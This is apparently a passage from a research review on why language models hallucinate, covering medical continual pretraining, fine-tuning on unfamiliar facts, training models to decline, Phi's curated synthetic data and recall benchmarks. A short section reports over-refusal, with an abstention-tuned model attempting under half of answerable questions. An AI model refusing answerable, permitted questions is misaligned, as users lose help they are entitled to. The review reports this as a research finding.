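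*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the training text. The team collected 7.3 million German medical documents from the web and used them to continue pretraining three general models, two with about 7 billion weights and one with 24 billion. They then merged each medical model with its original, taking a kind of weighted average of their weights, to restore its ability to follow instructions.

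GPT-4.1 checked each model's answers to 216 medical questions for various faults. Its instructions defined hallucination as presenting made-up facts, references or details as true, which is very close to this report's definition of fabrication. After the medical training, both smaller models hallucinated less, contradicted themselves less and were less often overconfident. The 24-billion-parameter model had few faults to begin with and showed no significant change.

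The smaller models' answers also became longer, so their drop in hallucination didn't come from writing less, unlike the curated model's drop on picture captions. However, the medical version of Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of its 216 answers, compared with 12 for the original. GPT-4.1 was the only judge, and no physician checked its decisions.

The table lists the main comparisons. "Own base" means the medical model started from the general model it is compared with, or from a closely related version.

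| Study | Pairing | Measure | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 4 medical and 7 general models, unmatched | Answers without hallucinations | General |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | PMC-LLaMA, Meditron and BioMistral with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model | Wrong answers | General |
| Jeong and colleagues | BioMistral and its own base | Accuracy on medical knowledge | Medical |
| Jeong and colleagues | Meditron and its own base | Accuracy on medical knowledge | General or tied |
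| Dorfner and colleagues | OpenBioLLM 70B and its own base | Accuracy on journal cases | About equal |
| Dorfner and colleagues | OpenBioLLM 70B and its own base | Recognising missing information | General |
| Dorfner and colleagues | JSL-MedMNX and its own base | Recognising missing information | Medical |
| Pandit and colleagues | UltraMedical and its own base | Detecting false answers from memory | Medical |
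| Pan and colleagues | MedGemma and its own base | Hallucinations on difficult prompts | Medical |
| Doll and colleagues | Two 7-billion-weight models and their own bases | Hallucinations in written answers | Medical |
| Doll and colleagues | A 24-billion-weight model and its own base | Hallucinations in written answers | No clear change |

Medical training looks better when the medical model is compared with its own base model, and better still when the comparison measures hallucination instead of accuracy. Medical models lose marks on accuracy tests for answering in the wrong form, which may explain some of the difference. However, there are only a few comparisons of each kind, and different teams made them with different models.

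Doll and colleagues' study is also the only one of these with a proper control for extra training. They trained another copy of Qwen2.5 7B, with the same settings, on an equal amount of randomly chosen German web text, in which under 1% of documents were medical. Average accuracy on four German medical tests was 59.1% for the original model, 61.7% after random web text and 64.9% after medical text. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from training on more German text of any sort. On the German version of MedQA, the copy trained on random text scored slightly higher than the medical one (53.2% against 52.6%), though the difference is well within the margin of error.

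The remaining gain seems to come more from subject matter than from vetting. The medical documents were web pages too. A language model labelled a sample of pages, with instructions to accept only scientific, accurate and well-structured medical text, and a smaller classifier then applied those labels to the rest. No expert checked the collection for accuracy, and the labelling model wrongly accepted some pages, including one on the health benefits of tiger nuts. The team didn't test the copy trained on random text for hallucinations, so part of the drop in hallucinations could also have come from training on more German text.

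## Teaching a trained model new facts and when to decline

A medical model starts as a general model that can already recall many facts, and its developers then add more. Several experiments suggest that adding facts can make a model worse at recalling the old ones, even when every new fact is true. The starting point for this research is *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), in which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on short factual questions with correct answers from Wikidata, a public database.

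### Sorting facts by what the model knows

The team first had to find out which facts were new to the model. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's default answer, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness.

| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
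|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Default answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Default answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Default answer never right, but some sampled answers right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | All 170 answers wrong | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

Some of the "unknown" facts may have been in the model's weights, since Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have stored. But the label works well in practice. Even after fine-tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

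### Slow learning, then more errors

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size with different shares of facts the model didn't know, and trained the model for up to 50 passes. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. It answered every question, so any drop in accuracy meant more false answers.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown facts had done almost no harm to accuracy, and deleting them from the training set gave nearly the same result. With longer training they lowered accuracy a lot, and the drop was larger when they made up more of the training set.

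A simple formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a fraction of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes, also 4.2 points.

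The damage was worst for the model trained only on unknown facts. It got 95.6% of the highly known test questions right at the best stopping point, but 55.8% after 50 passes.

All of these training facts were correct, so a filter for accuracy would have kept them. The mismatch between the facts and what the model already knew caused the damage. Strictly speaking, most of the resulting errors are misremembered facts rather than fabrications, because the model could once give the right answer.

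### Bad habits or damaged memories

Researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is that fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question, even when it lacks the relevant knowledge, and the model continues to do so afterwards. The other is interference, in which storing a new fact changes weights that old facts depend on.

Gekhman and colleagues lean towards the habit explanation. Their main evidence is that the harm spread to kinds of question absent from the training set. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. The effect was weaker on these questions, with a coefficient of −3.0 compared with −8.3 for the kinds of question in the training set.

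Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to distinguish between the explanations. They first reproduced the effect in small open models from Alibaba and Meta. In the main example, they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. There was no such drop when they trained it only on known facts.

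The team then taught the model that invented places were in real countries. One set of places had names recombined from real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and another had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Two more sets mixed the styles by replacing one or two pieces of a recombined name with pieces of code. If the model were only learning to answer without knowledge, all four sets should do equal harm. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the cosine between the model's internal representations of the invented places and of real cities, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

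| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, the score fell 39 points for the recombined names and at most 4 for the codes. This also counts against a third explanation, that new facts displace old ones because the model has run out of capacity, since a million codes should take up capacity too.

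Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. Each subject x has a vector kₓ, each answer y has a vector u_y, and the memory is a matrix W. The score for answer y to a question about x is u_y · Wkₓ, and the highest score wins. Learning that a new subject j has the answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by approximately

η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_j · k_h)

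where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece as well, because the two names have similar vectors. A random code has little overlap with Milan, so the same lesson hardly affects it.

When the model learns M new facts, the typical size of the total disturbance grows with the square root of the product of M and the mean squared overlap. Doubling the overlap should therefore do as much damage as quadrupling the number of facts. The model forgets an old fact when the disturbance exceeds the margin between the right answer and the next-best one, so it first forgets the facts it was less sure of. The theory is meant to predict only which conditions do more harm, not exact percentages.

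*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, by Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), found that similarity in question wording also matters when a model is fine-tuned on unknown facts. The team invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and main subject of study. Continued pretraining taught a model the facts for 2,000 of them, leaving the other 1,000 unknown. The team then fine-tuned the model on questions about known people. In some runs, they replaced all the questions of one type with questions about unknown people. Replacing the birth-year questions cut accuracy on other known people's birth years from 54.9% to 25.2%, while accuracy on the other three attributes fell by 0.6 to 3.2 points. A test with real facts from Wikidata showed a similar pattern.

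Even a few new facts did serious harm if the training set contained no known facts of the same type. This qualifies the linear trend in the earlier study, because the overall share of unknown facts doesn't show how they are distributed across types.

Dang and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. After learning new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the rest of the question. Penalising changes in the output of the attention layers reduced the errors on facts such as birth years, which suggests that the shift helped cause them.

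The errors also spread to questions with similar wording. In a set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions that used nearly the same words with a different meaning, such as whether a birth year is even instead of odd. It fell by 6.7% on questions that meant the same thing in different words.

The evidence for interference is good, but it doesn't rule out the habit explanation. A habit could be selective, so a model taught to guess about random codes might guess only when it sees one. The tests also used old facts that the model could already recall, but a habit of answering is more likely to matter for questions whose answers the model never learned, which are the ones that produce invented references.

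### Protecting what the model already knows

If interference is the problem, it should be possible to limit it. Kaplan and colleagues tried two main approaches.

| Training method | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Only feed-forward layers updated | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Only attention layers updated | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning | About 91% |
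| Known facts only | None supplied | 95.8% |

The first approach freezes some of the model's weights. The team froze the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and which earlier research links to storing facts, and updated only the attention layers. The model learned how to answer the questions but picked up almost no new facts, so it retained the old ones. This is useful to a developer who wants to change how a model behaves, but not to one who wants to teach it medicine.

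Self-distillation is more promising for that purpose. The model first trains on known facts for one pass, and the developer saves a copy. Training then continues on all the facts, with a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from the saved copy's. This reduced the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2. Penalizing changes to the weights themselves worked much less well, leaving accuracy on old facts between 78% and 84%, probably because even a small change in weights can alter an answer, while a large one may not.

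Self-distillation and attention-only training also reduced forgetting when the model was trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on old facts fell 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. An automatic judge rated the self-distilled model's replies slightly better than those of the ordinarily fine-tuned model, and the attention-only model's replies slightly worse.

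Dang and colleagues found an easier remedy: putting some known facts at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same data in random order worked less well. The remedy also helped with types of fact that the final batch did not include, so it does more than refresh the model's memory of particular answers.

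### How a model learns to decline

None of these methods teaches a model to respond well to questions it cannot answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how a model learns its response to such questions. They propose that a model cannot connect an unfamiliar training question with its answer, so it reduces its loss by learning a "blind guess" that suits the unfamiliar examples on average. It gives the same guess when it later meets an unfamiliar question.

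They tested this on Llama 2 7B. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were always B or C. The fine-tuned model chose B or C more often as the test questions became less familiar, but still tended to choose the right letter on familiar ones.

The more useful experiment used open trivia questions. The team fine-tuned three versions of the model.

1. With true answers to all the training questions, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
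2. With "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar training questions, it increasingly replied "I don't know".
3. With the same number of "I don't know" answers placed at random, it declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

The third result shows that a model doesn't learn when to decline just by seeing refusals. The refusals have to be for questions it can't answer, and those questions differ from model to model. A reference work, however accurate, therefore can't supply the right set of questions in advance.

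Rewards can also teach a model whether to guess or decline. Suppose a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 3. A guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average. If declining also loses 3 points, guessing is always at least as good. If declining scores 0, the model should answer only when p is above 0.6. When Kang and colleagues trained models under these two rules, those trained under the first guessed on unfamiliar questions, and those trained under the second declined to answer.

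Gekhman and colleagues also relabelled the unknown questions in the half-unknown training set with the answer "I don't know". After 50 passes, the model trained on the original answers got 39% of all test questions right and 61% wrong. The model trained on the relabelled set got 34% right and 21% wrong, and declined the rest. Relabelling thus cut false answers by nearly two thirds and only slightly reduced correct ones. It also stopped further training from making the answers less accurate. Microsoft used a related method to train Phi-4 to decline.

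Ordinary instruction data makes the problem harder because it mixes known and unknown claims within a single reply. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the replies in such a dataset into individual claims and tested whether a Qwen model with 4 billion weights could recall each one. They then built three versions of the training set, each with the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They meant to vary only the share of known claims, but the answers also differed somewhat in how many claims they contained. After training, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people.

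| Known claims in training | Biographies declined | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first declined often. A plausible reason is that its other training answers contained only known claims, so the refusals marked a consistent boundary between known and unknown. Replacing half of the known claims with unknown ones was enough to blur that boundary. The first model was more reliable, but it also gave far fewer correct facts.

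A model can also easily lose its ability to abstain when it is taught new facts. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took two chat models that declined appropriately when they lacked an answer and fine-tuned them on new facts, including questions and answers about news from the first half of 2025. The models learned the news almost perfectly. Human judges then rated their replies to a separate set of unanswerable questions, and both models scored 0 on a scale where 1 means that the model always acknowledged its ignorance.

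In one example, the researchers asked whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on 21 April 2025. The correct answer was Pope Francis. The original Llama model replied that it had no information about this, but after fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy". The model may have stopped declining partly because of the training format, since a training set that answers every question contains no examples of declining.

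Shen and colleagues' remedy is to freeze most of the weights, chosen at random, and add a penalty similar to self-distillation. They replace the subject of each training question with an invented one and penalise the model for responding differently from the original model. On the news data, this kept the abstention score at 0.98 for Llama and 1.00 for Qwen. Mixing other unfamiliar examples into the training data was less effective, scoring 0.65 and 0.78.

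Training a model to decline can also make it decline too often, as *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) warns. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two sizes of Trust-Align, a model fine-tuned to abstain when the supplied documents did not contain the answer. The smaller one correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before that training, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The test accepted answers from memory, which Trust-Align had learned to avoid, so the comparison put it at a slight disadvantage.

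### Internal signals for familiar names

To decline at the right moment, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. One feature was active for names the model could recall facts about, such as LeBron James. Another was active for unfamiliar names, including an invented player called Wilson Brown and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same features also distinguished familiar from unfamiliar films, songs and cities.

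These signals affected the models' answers. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma model, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed the feature, it declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature could make the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a name it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

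The features came from the base model, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot. Pretraining apparently produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and post-training then connected that signal to refusal. This helps explain how a few hundred well-chosen refusals can teach a general behaviour.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks something, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random.

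The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar to the model but the requested fact is not. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. For Karpathy, some of the "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. Recognising Karpathy's name seems to have been enough for the model to answer, whether or not it could recall his papers.

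This matters for scientific corpora, which name many researchers but don't contain everything each of them wrote. Training on more papers could make more names familiar and stop the model from declining when it should, although neither study tested this. The account is also incomplete. The Anthropic team had to change the features by large amounts to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

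### What this could explain about medical models

Medical fine-tuning should increase fabrication because it introduces many facts that the base model probably can't recall. Drug names also often resemble one another, which should increase interference. Fine-tuning might also have made OpenBioLLM 70B less likely to abstain, which could explain why it was worse than its base model at pointing out that a patient's record lacked some information.

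For now this is a hypothesis. None of the experiments on interference or abstention described above used a medical model, and Becker and colleagues list specialised fields among the settings that still need testing. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the earlier work it reviews on adding knowledge through fine-tuning did not measure hallucination.

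Many medical models also went through continued pretraining on articles, which differs from drilling a model on short answers. Dang and colleagues found interference in continued pretraining too, and it was more severe with more weight updates. With relatively few updates, replacing the known birth-year facts with new ones cut accuracy on old birth years from 65.5% to 56.0%. With far more updates, accuracy was 41.9% without the new facts and 1.9% with them. But the training text consisted of questions and answers about invented people, whereas real medical articles repeat much of what the base model already knows, which should offer some protection.

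The results for medical models are mixed on this point too. Doll and colleagues' two smaller models hallucinated less after medical training. Merging each trained model with its original version may have preserved old facts, but Kaplan and colleagues' results for weight penalties suggest that staying close to the original weights isn't enough. Much of the weakness in Jeong and colleagues' comparisons seems to have come from the form of the answers, not from forgetting.

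A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could sort medical facts by whether the base model can recall them, then train one copy on articles with many unknown facts and another on an equal amount of text with few. Testing both copies on old facts and on questions neither can answer would show how much of the weakness comes from the new facts.

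## The Phi models, trained on textbook-quality text

The Phi models are small general models that Microsoft Research has trained since 2023 on web text filtered for educational value and on textbooks and exercises that other models wrote. While the fine-tuning experiments taught models facts they lacked, Microsoft Research deliberately left many facts out of Phi's training data.

### From phi-1 to Phi-4

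The first Phi model, phi-1, writes computer code. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), it has 1.3 billion weights and was trained with about eight passes over 7 billion tokens of filtered web text and textbooks written by GPT-3.5, then fine-tuned on exercises. Later versions extended this approach to general subjects. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the result of a Premier League match on a particular day as an example of text that Microsoft filtered out. Such text might be good training data for the largest models, but Microsoft removed it to leave more of a small model's limited capacity for "reasoning".

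Phi-4 followed in December 2024, with 14 billion weights and about 10 trillion tokens of pretraining. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), 40% of those tokens were synthetic, meaning a model wrote them. Another 15% were web pages rewritten by a model, 15% were filtered web pages, 20% were code, and 10% came from papers, books and similar sources. Training went through the synthetic text almost 14 times and the web pages little more than once.

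To make the synthetic text, the team selected passages that contained a lot of reasoning and had a model turn them into exercises, discussions and worked problems. In some cases a model then criticised and revised the result. Abdin and colleagues argue that such text is easier to learn from because a model's solution reaches the answer step by step, whereas a person's may open with the final answer, before a model can work it out.

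The newer Phi models also emphasize reasoning. Microsoft Research's *Phi-Reasoning* (2025) describes a version of Phi-4 fine-tuned on reasoning examples from OpenAI's o3-mini. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that also handles images.

### Good at reasoning, poor at recall

The table compares the Phi-3 models with general models on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

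| Model | Weights | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| Phi-3-small | 7 billion | 75.7% | 58.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 78.0% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 63.6% | 72.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 61.7% | 75.2% |

Microsoft attributes Phi-3-mini's weak recall to its small size. Size can't be the whole explanation, and the training text probably matters too. Phi-3-medium has twice as many weights as Mistral 7B but scored slightly lower on TriviaQA, and Phi-3-small did worse than the smaller Phi-3-mini.

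On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the three Phi-3 models scored between 65.0% and 75.1%, compared with 63.2% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Curation may have removed some of these misconceptions from the training data, but differences in post-training could also explain the gap.

SimpleQA is a harder test of recall because many of its questions are about obscure facts, such as how many more votes Freeman Freeman-Thomas won than George Sandys in the 1906 Bodmin by-election. A ChatGPT-based grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) acknowledges that it is an open question whether models that do better on short answers also do better on long ones.

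| Model | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion weights) | 56.1 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3-medium (14 billion) | 31.2 | 44.6 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 42.9 | 75.6 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 49.0 | 80.0 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 74.6 | 39.4 |

GPT-4o helped produce Phi-4's training data, but Phi-4 beat it on science and mathematics tests. Phi-4 also beat GPT-4o on American mathematics contests held in November 2024, after the team had collected all the training text, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. On SimpleQA, Phi-4 scored lowest of the models compared, partly because it declined most of the questions.

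### What a filter for clear explanation removes

Abdin and colleagues ran experiments that isolate the effect of the training text fairly well. They trained models with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens each. They always took a quarter of the tokens from code and acquired sources such as papers and books, and varied the rest. The figures are differences in percentage points from the mixture they finally chose.

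| Remaining three quarters of the text | MATH | MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly synthetic | +4.0 | +3.7 | −3.0 |
| Synthetic and rewritten web pages | +1.2 | +1.2 | −3.7 |
| Synthetic and filtered web pages | −0.7 | +0.9 | +6.9 |
| Equal parts of all three | −5.4 | −3.6 | +3.3 |

TriviaQA was the only test that clearly benefited from web pages. In a more extreme experiment, the team trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone. It scored 4.9 points higher than Phi-3-medium on MATH but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. Abdin and colleagues report that models trained this way also hallucinated more, but they don't give a rate.

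The model may have hallucinated more because it copied false statements from the synthetic text, or because that text lacked the facts. When web pages rewritten by a model made up half of the text, the deficit on TriviaQA shrank from 14.8 points to 7.7. Those pages were also synthetic, but they kept facts from the web, so missing facts probably explain much of the deficit.

The filtering and rewriting can lose rare facts at several points, starting with the choice of web pages. Microsoft has not released Phi's filter, but *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) names an open tool for the same purpose, the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which scores pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. *SciLitLLM* (2024), which adapts models to scientific literature, prints the instructions for a similar scale that gives full marks only to text perfectly suited to primary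 or grade school. A clear account of how by-elections work could score well on such a scale, but a bibliography or a table of the votes cast in Bodmin in 1906 probably would not.

Phi-4's question filter may have had a similar effect. The team had a model answer each collected question several times. They discarded a question as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were entirely inconsistent. A model that doesn't know an obscure date will tend to guess a different one each time, so the filter is likely to discard questions about such dates as too hard or ambiguous.

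Rewriting can remove details even from a passage that is kept. One of the report's examples starts with a passage from a scientific paper about the need for further work on two genes, OXTR and BDNF. The model turned it into a multiple-choice exercise on stress and DNA methylation, a chemical change that affects how genes work. A critic model's feedback was to add more outside knowledge, and the next draft was about the hormone cortisol. Neither printed draft mentions OXTR or BDNF.

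This hurts recall. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models are much better at answering questions about facts that many training documents support. Repeating a textbook 14 times can help a model learn its contents, but it doesn't add any information about Bodmin.

The Phi-4 team recognised this trade-off and added fact-rich web pages to the final mixture, even though a mostly synthetic mixture had scored slightly better on average. After pretraining, Phi-4 still scored 0.7 points lower than Phi-3-medium on TriviaQA, but 8.9 points higher on MATH.

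### How post-training changed Phi-4's answers

Before its developers took steps to reduce fabrication, Phi-4 almost never declined questions it couldn't answer. For example, it would make up a plausible answer when asked for the 297th-highest-ranked tennis player. The developers therefore trained it to decline trivia questions it usually got wrong and unanswerable variants of real questions. These examples and safety data together made up only 1–5% of the text in the later stages of post-training.

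OSS Report's *phi 4*, an independent summary of the model, gives percentages for the chart of SimpleQA results in the technical report. The shares of right answers below are 100% minus the other two shares.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| Wrong | 90.0% | 15.8% |
| Declined | 3.2% | 81.1% |
| Wrong answers per attempt | 93% | 84% |

Wrong answers fell by more than four fifths, although Phi-4 knew no more than before. It also gave fewer than half as many right answers, though some of the earlier ones were presumably lucky guesses. The refusals were at least somewhat selective, because random refusals would have reduced right and wrong answers by the same proportion. But when Phi-4 did answer, it was still wrong about five times out of six. Abdin and colleagues also warn that it sometimes invents a biography when asked about a plausible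 name.

Despite this improvement, the usual SimpleQA score fell during post-training, from 6.9 to 5.2 on the figures above. It is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempts that are correct. With C% right and A% attempted, it equals 200C ÷ (100 + A). The technical report also calls its 3.0 an F1 score, but that number is closer to the share of all questions answered correctly. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones gives a score that rose from about −83 to −13.

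### General models in 2026

Newer tests of recall are meant to fix SimpleQA's weaknesses. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made *SimpleQA Verified* by removing duplicates and wrong labels, which left 1,000 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 score on it, 55.6. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test whose answers all appear in Wikipedia. Models have very likely trained on those facts, so a wrong answer on this test is more likely to reflect poor learning or recall than a gap in the corpus.

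*AA-Omniscience* (2025) penalises wrong answers, with a net score that is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Its 6,000 questions cover business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. One of them, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), asks for the year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a particular phrase, and the prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer.

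Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0 when it came out in November 2025, giving nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. In October 2026 the company released a harder version without the questions that had become too easy. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

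For two of these models, we can use the published figures to calculate the share of attempts that were wrong, ignoring partly right answers. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, and its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong, so about 24% of its attempts were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and under 5% wrong, so only about 7% of its attempts were wrong. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon was much better at declining questions it couldn't answer correctly.

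The test's own "hallucination rate" measures something different: the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not right. A model that knows very little can score very well on it. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. By this measure, Phi-4's rate on SimpleQA would be 16%, even though 84% of its attempts were wrong.

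The strongest general models now recall more than Phi-4 did, and a far smaller share of the answers they attempt are wrong. But they were tested on different questions, and they are about two years newer and probably many times larger. Artificial Analysis suggested in 2025 that size might explain why xAI's Grok 4, with a reported 3 trillion weights, had the highest accuracy at the time. The comparison therefore can't show how much of Phi-4's weakness came from its training text. The experiments with different training mixtures are better evidence for that.

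### Synthetic textbooks and scientific papers

The Phi models are arguably weak evidence about scientific corpora, because so much of their training text came from other models. A generated textbook can contain fabrications from the model that produced it, and nobody has peer-reviewed it. Abdin and colleagues report that many of the questions they collected lacked accurate solutions. They replaced the answers with generated ones, using majority votes to improve accuracy, but most of the generated answers can share the same mistake.

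The objection is partly right. Scientific papers also contain far more names, dates and references than textbooks do, so training on papers would not necessarily weaken recall in the same way. But Phi-4's training text included papers from arXiv and PubMed Central, and some of the passages used to create its exercises came from scientific papers. The loss of rare facts also doesn't depend on who writes the textbook, since even a flawless one by a human expert would leave out the Bodmin result. Galactica's corpus kept the references, and the model still invented papers when the correct paper had been cited only once.

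### A cleaner test

Nobody outside Microsoft can repeat the Phi experiments exactly. For commercial reasons, the phi-1 team withheld some details of how it generated its textbooks. Microsoft's later data summary for Phi-4 (2025) gives the amount of text as between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens.

Better-documented models avoid this problem. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small model and names its main datasets and filter thresholds. Its web text includes DCLM-edu, the part of the DCLM collection that scored well for educational value. The model was trained on filtered text from the start, and the threshold only rose later, from 2.75 to 3.2, so IMU-1 is not a test of the filter. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a general model trained on a similar schedule that eventually kept only the top 35% of documents by educational score.

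Researchers could compare these datasets directly by training one model on DCLM and another on DCLM-edu, keeping everything else the same, and testing both on rare facts. A third model could train on DCLM-edu plus FineWiki, the wiki text that IMU-1 also used, to see whether encyclopaedia text restores the facts that the filter removes.

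## When bad training text does cause false statements

The Phi filters removed rare facts along with poor text, but leaving poor text in does harm too. Researchers have studied this harm by searching training corpora for the source of a model's errors and by deliberately adding bad text to a corpus.

### Tracing errors to the training text

For *HALoGEN*, researchers collected about 150,000 model replies to prompts of nine kinds, then looked for the origin of some of the errors.

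1. They split each reply into the smallest parts that can be right or wrong separately, such as the packages that a program imports, the titles in a list of references or the individual statements in a biography.
2. Software checked each part against one source chosen for the task. It looked up packages in the official Python index and titles in Semantic Scholar, and compared summaries with the original article.
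3. For some tasks, the researchers searched training corpora for the parts that had failed the check.

A language model did some of the checking. People reviewed 100 of its decisions per task and agreed with 91% of them for summaries, 92% for simplified texts and 83% for meetings between historical figures.

If the corpus contains the correct fact, the researchers attribute the error to poor recall. If it contains a false version, or a true statement that misleads out of context, the model may have copied it. If it contains neither, they call the error fabrication. A corpus can also contain both the correct fact and a false version, such as news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and false claims on conspiracy sites that he was born in Kenya.

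| Task | Errors examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Python packages | 25–73 invented names from each of eight models | 38–72% of the names appear in the corpus |
| US senators' universities | 500 cases | The corpus commonly contains the correct university |
| Historical meetings that never took place | 100 from each of three models | The two names rarely appear in the same document |
| Summaries of news articles | 100 false statements from the more accurate models | 83% garble the article, 17% add an outside fact |
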